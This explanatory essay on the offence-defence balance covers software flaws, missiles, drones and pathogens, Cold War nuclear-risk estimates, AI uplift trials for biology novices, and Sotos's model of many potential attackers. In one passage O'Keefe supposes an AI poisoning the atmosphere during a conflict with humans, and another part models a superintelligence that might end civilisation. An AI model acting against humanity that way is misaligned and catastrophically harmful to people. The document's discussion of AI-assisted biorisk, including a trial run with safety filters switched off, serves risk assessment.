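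Critics have raised more basic objections. Many weapons serve both attack and defence, and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried and failed to single out the offensive ones. Equipment for bridging rivers is a rare clear case, since armies need it mainly to advance. States often misjudge the balance, and they also change it deliberately to suit their plans. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera defined the balance broadly, including diplomacy and domestic politics as well as technology and geography. His critics replied that this definition made his main prediction, that war is likelier when conquest is easy, close to a tautology. Davis, Finel and colleagues, in *Correspondence*, criticised both his work and Glaser and Kaufmann's in separate letters. According to Lynn-Jones, their critics faulted Glaser and Kaufmann for ignoring how the two sides' choices interact and for confusing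 the balance with power and skill. Several researchers tested versions of the theory against the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars, and concluded that it failed.

Lynn-Jones finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but he thinks scholars should stop looking for "the" balance. Some definitions treat the balance as a property of the world's technology, with one value for everybody at a given time. Others define it for two particular states and include their geography and the skill of their armies. The phrase "technology favours destruction" assumes the first kind of balance, which he considers extremely difficult to measure.

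The concept has the same problem in computer security. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For instance, attackers choose when to strike and need only one success, but defenders design the network and can monitor it. Researchers also disagree about whether to compare money spent, damage done, political influence or even inconveniences such as remembering thirty passwords. Published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask whether a new technology shifts the advantage towards attackers or defenders.

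Even a perfect measurement of the balance would not show how much harm to expect. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because modest forces are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when the balance is intermediate, because deterrence is expensive and any war is large. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. This last result may hold for conquest, but it is little reassurance if weapons could kill a billion people in a short war.

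### When both sides spend more

A defender who can afford only half a wall gains little, because the attacker can walk around it. Doubling the spending completes the wall and makes it far more than twice as valuable. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that if France and Germany had both spent twice as much, the war would have gone noticeably better for France.

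They ask how the balance changes when both sides' investments grow together. They write A for the attacker's investment, D for the defender's, and F(A, D) for the attacker's expected success. If only the ratio of A to D mattered, an attacker spending $6 million against a defender's $2 million would expect the same success as one spending $3 million against $1 million. They test this by holding the ratio fixed and raising both amounts. In their two main models, the attacker's expected success first rises and then falls, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

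One model of a ground invasion has a border with ten points where the attacker might strike. Neither side can usefully place more than one unit of force at any point, and breaking through takes more than twice the defender's strength there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. When each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at the chosen point, which destroys two-tenths of the attacking force, so 0.8 units get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, the figure falls back to 0.8. With five each, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot fit enough force into any of them to overcome it.

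The Normandy landings of 1944 had some of these features. Allied deception forced the Germans to guard many beaches, and the Allies were already landing nearly as many troops at once as they could, which seriously congested Sword Beach. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that much larger forces on both sides would have helped the Germans, who could have defended every plausible landing site more easily.

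### A hundred software flaws

The second model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about but the people who could repair them don't. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share s of them. The attacker finds 100 × s flaws, and the defender misses a fraction 1 − s of those, so the attacker can exploit an expected 100 × s × (1 − s) flaws.

| Share each side finds (s) | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can exploit | Chance of at least one |
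| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 0.1 | about 10% |

At first, better tools mostly help the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side can find more than half the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, who has already found most of what the attacker discovers. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 90 per cent of them, the attacker can exploit nine, the same number as when each side finds 10 per cent.

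The last column is much less encouraging. If a thief gains a little from each flaw, a fall from 25 flaws to nine is a real improvement. But if any one flaw is enough to cause a disaster, the defender is barely safer at 90 per cent than at 50, and has to find nearly every flaw before the danger drops much. Even if growth eventually favours defence in the sense of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, there may first be a long period in which a catastrophic attack is almost certain to be possible.

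The result also depends on the two sides finding flaws independently. If they use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If they find exactly the same ones, the attacker is left with none. New flaws help the attacker, but the model assumes that nobody adds any during the period, whereas programmers add them constantly. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

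The model also treats a flaw as harmless once both sides have found it, regardless of who found it first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery as a race. An attacker who makes an effort a finds the flaw at a rate ra, and the defender finds it at a rate m, so the attacker's chance of being first is ra/(ra + m). Doubling both rates leaves this chance unchanged, but the defender can still gain in other ways. Searching costs the attacker money, and a flaw that the defender will probably find first may not be worth looking for. Quick repair after a break-in also limits the damage if the damage is reversible.

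These models now matter in practice because artificial intelligence multiplies the searching that both sides can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) left open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders such as hospitals and power companies need reliable tools, whereas an attacker can tolerate tools that often fail. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) also describes how each unit of spending on defensive AI achieves less as the attacker's AI adapts to it.

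Defenders also vary greatly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to organisations that lag behind in security. If attackers find 90 of the 100 flaws and a well-run bank has also found 90, nine remain exploitable. A neglected hospital that has found only 30 is left with 63. The same technological advance can therefore move one organisation past the dangerous middle and another further into it.

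### Missiles, drones and pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the rise and fall. A fully defended point must withstand nearly any attack, and enough spending must make it possible to defend every point fully. At some lower level of spending, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at any point.

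Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose an interceptor destroys its target 80 per cent of the time, the defender fires one at each incoming missile, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles would then produce two hits on average, and 1,000 would produce 200. The share that gets through stays the same, so growth on both sides means more hits. With three interceptors per missile, the defender could reduce the 200 to eight, but eight nuclear warheads could still destroy eight cities. A complete wall of interceptors would solve the problem in theory, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They conclude that growth on both sides probably favours attack at every scale.

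Drones may be different, because a defensive drone can hover in place, coordinate with its neighbours and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm might therefore fill the air around a target, which Garfinkel and Dafoe consider plausible but far from certain. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, argue that drones could strengthen Taiwan's defence against an invasion by wearing down the attacking force and making it harder to supply. This would work only if Taiwan could buy drones cheaply and keep production going, and the benefit would come as much from production lines and training as from the drones themselves.

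In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect the developers of the most advanced AI models to encounter dangerous capabilities before others do. This gives them time to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But they warn that biotechnology may favour attack so heavily that even superior models would not be enough to defend against it. They do not estimate how likely this is.

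Whether pathogens could follow the rise and fall depends on what defenders have to cover. Sotos's million separate countermeasures would be far too many points to defend. With general defences such as clean air and masks, defenders have to protect buildings and people, which are numerous but finite, and they can stop an outbreak without covering all of them. However, the last of the four conditions is less reassuring when a disease can spread. An attack that infects only a few people has almost completely failed on the first day, but those few are enough to start an outbreak.

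### More than one balance

So far the attacker and defender have been fixed, but rival states can each attack or defend. In a 2026 essay, the blog The Course Correct argues from this that no single offence-defence balance exists. Two of the essay's three imaginary countries are rivals, Countryland on an open plain and Nationplace in the mountains. Countryland would have to spend three times as much to seize half of Nationplace as Nationplace would spend to stop it, a balance of 3:1. But Nationplace has built its forces for attack, and could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend on defence, a balance of 1:6.

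Multiplying the two gives the compound balance, 3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6, or 1:2. This compares the cost of both countries' attacks with the cost of both countries' defences, and here attack is cheaper. Countryland is bad at attacking but even worse at defending, so it may feel pressure to strike first, which the 3:1 balance alone would not show.

The compound figure is not a prediction of war. Countryland must still outspend Nationplace three to one for its invasion to succeed, and if it can't, attacking may be hopeless however poor its own defences are. The essayist accepts that the strategic situation determines who attacks, if anyone does.

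Countryland then builds enormous walls, which raise the cost of invading it until the balance on that side is 1:1. The compound balance with Nationplace improves from 1:2 to 3:1. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of highly contagious biological weapons. It had never used them against Countryland because it feared the disease would spread back to its own people, and it couldn't afford the biodefences to prevent that. The walls now provide that protection at no cost to Stateground, so Countryland's defence against Nationplace has made it cheaper for Stateground to attack.

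The essayist supposes that the compound balance with Stateground is now 1:50 and takes the geometric mean of the two conflicts, √(3 × 0.02), which gives about 1:4 for the whole system. The essayist admits that using an average is questionable. For catastrophic risk, the worst conflict usually matters more than the typical one. If Countryland had nine rivals at 3:1 and one at 1:50, the same method would give about 1.8:1, which looks like a modest advantage for defence, even though the tenth rival could still destroy the country.

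The story is invented, and walls that stop armies might not stop germs, but missile defence is a more realistic version of the problem. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping a missile. Against a full attack by 1,000 missiles, they would stop about 80 and about 920 would get through. But if the country struck first and left its enemy with only 50 missiles, it could fire two interceptors at each and expect just two to get through. The interceptors are therefore much more useful to a country that starts a nuclear war than to one that is attacked without warning. A rival has good reason to fear them, even if the country that owns them sincerely regards them as defensive.

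The essay criticises the view that safety comes mainly from speeding up defensive technologies, which it calls "naive defensive acceleration". The essayist thinks people concerned with catastrophic risk put too much effort into speeding up defence and too little into alliances and the political institutions that investigate and remove threats. The argument is strongest for rival states, where each side can attack and watches what the other builds. It is weaker for a lone terrorist with a pathogen, because there is no concern that vaccines will make the terrorist feel insecure. The essay itself treats the defender's role as fixed in such cases and some defensive biotechnology as very promising.

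### What survives of the phrase

"Technology favours destruction" is too vague to be true or false. Whether attack or defence has the advantage can depend on who is attacking, what they want, how much both sides have invested and whether a third country is watching. In software, greater capability on both sides may help attackers today and defenders later, while more missiles on both sides probably help the attacker at every stage.

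The cost ratio is also a poor guide to whether the world is vulnerable. It heavily favours arsonists, yet cities survive because they can afford fire safety and have chosen to pay for it. If a pathogen cost $100,000 to make and a complete defence cost $50,000, the ratio would favour defence, but nobody would be protected until someone put the defence in place. Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability depends on whether the attack is within a small group's means and whether the defence is in place.

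The objections to a single worldwide balance do not apply to a narrower claim that specifies the attacker and the aim: some particular technology might let a small group kill a large part of humanity, at a price the group can afford, before the rest of the world has paid for adequate protection. This could happen even if attack later loses its advantage. In the example of the 100 flaws, defence wins in the end, but only after both sides have passed through the levels of capability at which an attacker who needs a single flaw can almost certainly find one.

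## What does the record so far show?

Weapons and tools have improved enormously since the Middle Ages, so if better technology generally favoured destruction, some sign of it should have appeared by now. Maxwell Tabarrok looked for one in his essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* and found very little. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head of the world's population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. By his reading, war killed people at about the same rate in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft.

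Tabarrok adds the examples of computing and genome sequencing. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but when he wrote, viruses and ransomware had not overrun the internet and no major country had gained a decisive advantage. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, but biological attacks have not become noticeably more common or more harmful.

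Tabarrok's explanation, which he admits is underdeveloped, is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore makes everyone both stronger and more vulnerable, and may leave the balance of power much as it was. He allows that some threshold may lie ahead, but thinks anyone who expects one needs a lot of evidence.

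### What war deaths can measure

Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, the fullest reply, argues that a worldwide death rate can't measure the balance because it exists only between particular parties. Strong defence can also raise the number of deaths, as in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 per cent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago must have controlled far less than 1 per cent. Attackers have done well by this measure, although states also grew through settlement, purchase and better administration.

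Another reader objected that technology has shifted the balance many times. Castles helped defenders until cannon could knock down the walls, and machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders until tanks arrived. These shifts went in both directions, which may be one reason the death rate has no trend.

The graph also makes the death rate look steadier than it was, because its scale is logarithmic and each step up the axis multiplies the rate by the same amount. A rise from 2 to 200 deaths per 100,000 people takes up no more space than a rise from 0.02 to 2. In a world of eight billion people, the first rise would be from 160,000 deaths a year to 16 million. O'Keefe accepts that the lack of a trend is still interesting, but a rate that moves this much is only loosely stable.

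O'Keefe also thought the worst wars were getting worse. As he read the graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, and several did in each century afterwards. One reader replied that earlier wars had been just as terrible for the countries fighting them. That reader said the English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population but barely affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. Another reader argued that extreme wars are too rare to establish a trend, and O'Keefe later wrote that this argument had moved him a long way from his original view.

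The same scarcity of extreme wars weakens Tabarrok's case. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, about 1.2 billion deaths today, is roughly twenty times the toll of the Second World War. If wars that killed that share of the world's population happened once in a thousand years on average, a 600-year record would more likely than not contain none. For most of those 600 years, nobody had the means to fight such a war.

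Wars between states are also poor evidence about what one person can do. Rapid-fire guns and explosives have greatly increased the number of people a lone attacker can kill in an afternoon, even if armies are as evenly matched as ever. Tabarrok's explanation for stability doesn't cover attackers who expect to die, because they have nothing to defend afterwards. O'Keefe, writing about conflict between humans and artificial intelligence, similarly argues that an AI that poisoned the atmosphere would not need to protect itself if it didn't depend on people or breathable air. He adds that a temporary advantage can be enough.

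### Motive without means

Cheap genome sequencing is a good test of Tabarrok's view only if the cost of reading DNA was what held attackers back. A biological attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, laboratory skill, materials and a way to spread the agent. Making one requirement a million times cheaper may not change the number of attacks while another is still missing. The number could then rise quickly once the last requirement is met.

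David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". The few people who do want to commit it rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most groups to having both the intent and the means to kill on a large scale. It had money, members with scientific training and several years to work. Its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths, and its sarin attacks killed far fewer people than its stockpile could have. The most notorious, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

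This case is reassuring about capability, since a rich and determined group with trained scientists failed at nearly everything it tried. It is much less reassuring about motive, because it shows that a well-organised group can want to kill on a vast scale. People in Tokyo were protected largely by the cult's technical failures. One group in the 1990s is far too small a sample to estimate how many others would try with better tools.

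### How close the Cold War came to nuclear war

For decades, states have had enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people. People who have studied the record disagree enormously about whether it shows that states can be trusted with them. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly put it at one in a hundred. Both estimates were personal judgements. In *CMC at 60*, Hellman (2022) put the risk of a similar crisis escalating to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 per cent, because the details of the 1962 crisis had convinced him that humanity would have little chance of surviving ten like it.

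Lundgren (2013) tried to calculate the risk of nuclear war over the whole Cold War in *What Are the Odds?* He started with crises, and put the risk from the Cuban missile crisis at 21.3 per cent, halfway between Bundy's estimate and the middle of Kennedy's range. He assumed that war would first require a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would lead to nuclear war. No such provocation occurred, which is some evidence that one was less likely than it had seemed, so he lowered his figure to 11.5 per cent. He treated all the other crises as equal to one more Cuba and, since the world survived those too, arrived at 14.3 per cent for all the crises together.

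Lundgren next considered false alarms and accidents. He weighted each known mishap by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack, and the weights added up to 100 units. He started by assuming a 10 per cent chance of a mistake per unit, but treated this as equivalent to having seen only half a mistake in five units. He then counted one actual mistake in the 100 units, which gives (0.5 + 1)/(5 + 100), or about 1.4 per cent per unit. After allowing for the chance that a mistake would lead to war, he put the risk from mishaps during the Cold War at 34.9 per cent.

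The single mistake happened on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence for this. Sunlight had caused the satellites' error. Lundgren counts the episode as a mistake by the Soviet system, which had produced a convincing false warning, and notes that Petrov broke standard procedure. One could also argue that Petrov did his job correctly. Leaving the incident out lowers Lundgren's estimate of the risk from mishaps from 34.9 to 14.6 per cent, so more than half of the estimate depends on how one interprets Petrov's decision.

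Lundgren estimates that crises and mishaps together gave a 44.3 per cent chance of nuclear war over 44 years, or about 1.3 per cent a year. His estimate rises to 60.9 per cent when he includes conventional wars that might have escalated and allows for crises happening at worse times. By the late 1970s, both superpowers were under pressure to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, before incoming warheads could destroy them. He estimates that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would then have had a 36.9 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, compared with 14.1 per cent in 1962.

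These figures are much less precise than their decimal places imply. Several important inputs are Lundgren's own guesses, such as a 30 per cent chance that a mistaken alarm during a crisis would lead to war. When he halves or doubles all ten inputs in the optimistic direction, the 60.9 per cent falls to 16.4, and when he does so in the pessimistic direction, it rises to 94.7. He argues that the central estimate is still the best available. That is fair if one accepts the model, but someone who starts with more optimistic inputs can use the same model and get a much lower figure.

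Bostrom cites the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller as holding that the chance of nuclear war has always been very small. Waltz credits deterrence, arguing that the damage from retaliation would be so certain and so enormous that even reckless leaders become careful. Mueller thinks the weapons mattered less, and argues that after two world wars the major powers did not want a third. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* is closer to their view. It estimates the risk at about 0.38 per cent a year, based on history, experts and forecasters. This is less than a third of Lundgren's yearly figure for the Cold War, but it applies to the present, when the political situation is different.

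The absence of nuclear war can't settle the dispute. Lundgren calculates that 66 years without a general war between great powers is statistically compatible with any yearly chance from zero to 4.4 per cent, and the same arithmetic applies to 66 years without a nuclear war. Near misses are more informative but also more ambiguous. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered it or might have done so, and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. An optimist can point out that people or safety devices stopped all thirteen, while a pessimist can reply that a safe system would not have needed to stop so many. The count doesn't show how many further barriers remained each time or whether they could have failed together, and we would need to know both to decide between these views.

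Even a high estimate of the probability of nuclear war would not show that the Cold War nearly brought devastation in Bostrom's sense. Lundgren considers a nuclear war that kills 300 million people, about 8 per cent of the average world population in 1962 and 1983, the years he rates most dangerous. He also considers a war followed by a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sunlight and harvests fail, and supposes that this would kill 80 per cent of humanity. The first war would fall well below Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for deaths, though it might still qualify as devastation if the world economy collapsed. The Cold War also involved a few powerful states with reasons to fear one another, so it provides little evidence about whether small groups are gaining comparable power.

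### What novices can do in a laboratory

Researchers can test part of that question directly by measuring whether new tools help novices do difficult biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory working on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading large language models (the AI behind chatbots) of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

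Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on some intermediate work. For instance, 68.8 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, although a difference of that size could be chance. They also tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

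The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect, so it does not show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks proved so hard that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, including finding the materials and setting up a laboratory. Still, five novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, which is striking even though researchers had simplified the tasks and provided the laboratory.

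Later work suggests that the result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. A more accurate model removes that obstacle, and they also found that models from 2026 were more accurate on the same kind of question. Many people had assumed that the main obstacle was tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words), which would be more lasting.

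Novices have gained much more from AI on work they can do at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, human experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and recent models working alone between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices evidently failed to draw on much of what the models could do. Better training or easier software could narrow that gap without any advance in AI.

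The AI developer Reflection ran a smaller trial before releasing its Beam model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. This is weak evidence of safety because the trial had few participants, one result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

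The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the evidence on whether AI gives practical help with biological weapons mixed. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but a more recent one found substantial help on tasks that stand in for acquiring such a weapon. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Specialised AI tools for biology are less well protected, and a survey of 375 of them found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards. The report doesn't estimate whether attackers or defenders will gain more, but it lists ways defenders could gain, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, reducing the spread of disease indoors and using AI to develop vaccines faster.

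The evidence on computer security is less comforting than Tabarrok's account of a stable balance. Bengio and colleagues cite an industry figure of an 87 per cent rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in one year, and reports that criminals now exploit newly disclosed flaws faster. They think other causes probably contributed more to these trends than AI did, and note that better detection may explain some of the recorded increase in attacks. As of February 2026, AI had mostly made familiar attacks faster and larger in scale, without creating new kinds, though attackers and defenders have both had considerably stronger models since then. Bengio and colleagues expect the balance between them to depend partly on choices about research funding and who gets access to the strongest models.

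### What survivors can conclude

Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because anyone able to ask about it will find that humanity has survived, whether the odds were very good or very bad. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation limit what anyone could observe.

Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe over the past century was equally likely to have been 1 per cent or 90 per cent. No catastrophe happened. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, as Lundgren treats it, the probability of the 90 per cent hypothesis falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, because 0.10/(0.10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.09. But if the catastrophe would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would see a century without one under either hypothesis. On one view, survival is then not evidence for either hypothesis, and the probability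 should stay at 50 per cent.

If a catastrophe would leave survivors, the answer lies somewhere in between. One way to find it is to calculate, under each hypothesis, the share of people expected to be alive afterwards who would see a clean record. If the catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people, that share is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36 per cent, under the dangerous hypothesis and almost 100 per cent under the safe one. The dangerous hypothesis therefore has a probability of about 0.36/(0.36 + 1), or 26 per cent.

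| Share of people the catastrophe would kill | Probability of the dangerous hypothesis after a clean record |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9% |
| 15% (Bostrom's threshold for devastation) | 10% |
| 80% (Lundgren's nuclear winter) | 26% |
| Everyone | 50% |

Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction. Some argue that being alive is itself evidence, because a safe world is more likely to contain people. Counting that evidence brings every row of the table back to 9 per cent. An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports treating survival as evidence. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, who all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being killed, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The example fits people who were already alive in 1962 better than people born since, who might never have existed if the crisis had gone differently.

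The selection effect therefore seriously weakens only arguments that extinction must be unlikely because it hasn't happened. It hardly affects Tabarrok's evidence, because if cheap sequencing had led to a series of attacks that each killed thousands, billions of people would still be alive to notice. The absence of such attacks is evidence that the tools available so far have not made them easy or attractive enough for anyone to succeed.

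That evidence is still mostly about older tools. Tabarrok's graph covers six centuries, but fewer than seventy years of it fall in the nuclear age, and it ends before the AI models that Hong and colleagues tested existed. Repeated trials like theirs are a better guide to new capabilities than the history of attacks, because they can reveal a growing ability before anyone has used it in an attack.

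## How do small chances of disaster add up when many people could cause one?

If N people each have a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718, so the risk depends almost entirely on the product Np.

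Suppose each person capable of causing a catastrophe independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. A thousand such people then give a yearly chance of about 0.1 per cent, and a million give about 63 per cent. The second figure is below 100 per cent because in some years two or more people would act, and in others nobody would. Over ten years, the thousand have about a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while the million are almost certain to cause one. A weapon that becomes easier to use can therefore become a far greater threat because more people can use it, even if each of them is no more dangerous than before.

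### Sotos's model

Sotos turned this arithmetic into a model of how long a technical civilisation lasts. In the model, N people or groups are able to end civilisation, and each has a chance p of doing so in any given year. If N and p stay constant, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − p)^(Ny). Setting this equal to one half gives the median lifetime, by which half of all such civilisations would have collapsed. It is about 0.7/(Np) years, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7. If p is one in a million, the median lifetime is about 700,000/N years.

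| Capable people | Chance of collapse in a year | Median lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 693 years |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 231 years |
| 30,000 | 3% | 23 years |
| 180,000 | 16% | under 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | about 8 months |

The 180,000 figure is Sotos's count of scientists who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) accepts that an attacker might need money as well as knowledge. He counts 2,755 people and families who could pay for a $1 billion attack, which gives a median lifetime of 251 years. If one of them had a 15 per cent chance of carrying out an attack each year, the median would drop to about four years.

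Sotos thinks a yearly chance of one in a million per person is probably too low for people who really know how to end civilisation. But with 180,000 capable people, even that rate would have given civilisation only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting the eleven years since 2015. The most likely explanation for its survival is that very few of these scientists could carry out such an attack, since publishing five papers does not give anyone a weapon or a way to deliver it.

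The number of capable people may not stay constant either. If it started at 3,000 and doubled every decade, the median lifetime would fall from 231 years to about 41.

Better defences would lower p, because fewer attempts would succeed. Sotos doubts that defenders can keep up, partly because they need time to distribute a remedy. He also argues that repairing a living body takes deeper understanding than damaging it, and that medicines, unlike weapons, have to be safe. Researchers produced covid-19 vaccines very quickly, but by 2021 they had spent 40 years trying to make one for HIV without success. These difficulties are a good reason to expect medicine to fail against some attacks, but a weaker reason to expect p to stay constant for centuries, because medicine is not the only defence.

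### The missing aliens

Sotos also offers his model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy of more than 100 billion stars. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already proposed that every species able to build rockets soon learns to engineer its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

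In Sotos's model, half of all civilisations survive one median lifetime and a quarter survive two. After 80 median lifetimes, only one in 2^80 is left, or about one in 10^24. If the median were 100 years, this would take 8,000 years. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents almost all dead matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads between the stars. Sotos thinks the collapse in his model is fast and thorough enough to count as a Great Filter.

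This explanation works only if almost no civilisation escapes. If one in a million found lasting protection in time, 10^18 out of 10^24 would survive. Civilisations would also have to develop dangerous biotechnology before they settled other stars on a large scale. The sky would look just as empty if life hardly ever began, so the absence of aliens is little evidence that humanity faces this particular danger.

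### Testing the assumptions

The model can account for people who are not equally dangerous by counting someone with three times the usual chance of causing a disaster as three people. Sotos shows that this works well as long as nobody's yearly chance exceeds about 10 per cent.

He uses the same method to argue that the first superintelligent machine would matter little in a world where thousands of people could already end civilisation. If the machine were no more likely to do so than any one of 3,000 such people, adding it would shorten the median lifetime of civilisation by only 28 days, but that assumption is very doubtful. He also considers a machine with a 5 per cent yearly chance of ending civilisation, the same risk as about 50,000 of these people. Adding that machine to the 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13, so it would matter.

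The assumption that motive stays constant is more doubtful. The model gives each person a new, independent chance of acting every year, but the wish to destroy civilisation may be a lasting trait of a few people. Suppose a million people have the means, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being someone who would use them at once. The chance of catastrophe in the first year is still 63 per cent. But if nothing happens, none of the million was such a person, and any later danger comes from newcomers. With 30,000 newcomers a year, the yearly chance falls to about 3 per cent. Reality probably lies between these two cases, since a person who is harmless at 30 may be deluded or vengeful at 50.

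Putting a best guess for p into the formula can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose a million people are capable of causing a disaster, and p is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The average is about one in two million, which would give civilisation less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten years. The correct chance is about 50 per cent, because civilisation would almost certainly survive at the lower figure.

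People also do not act independently. Bostrom expects that if somebody destroyed a city with a home-made nuclear bomb, people everywhere would see it as something a person could do, and more would do it. Imitation matters less if the first success ends civilisation, though failed attacks could still inspire others. Failed attacks could also lead governments to tighten security, an effect missing from Sotos's model because it does not include near misses. Obstacles that everyone faces also limit the risk. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a type of weapon cannot work at all, the risk from it cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many people try.

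At present, the least realistic assumption may be that one person could cause such a disaster alone. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree with Bostrom that some people would want mass destruction. But they think an attack that could end humanity would be much harder for an individual than for a group, and a group's members would usually have to share an ideology that justified it. They find three plausible ideologies: that the world must be destroyed so a better one can replace it, that humanity must go so nature can recover, and that the way to end suffering is to end human life. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the third. They judge the chance of terrorists causing existential harm to be extremely low in the near to medium term.

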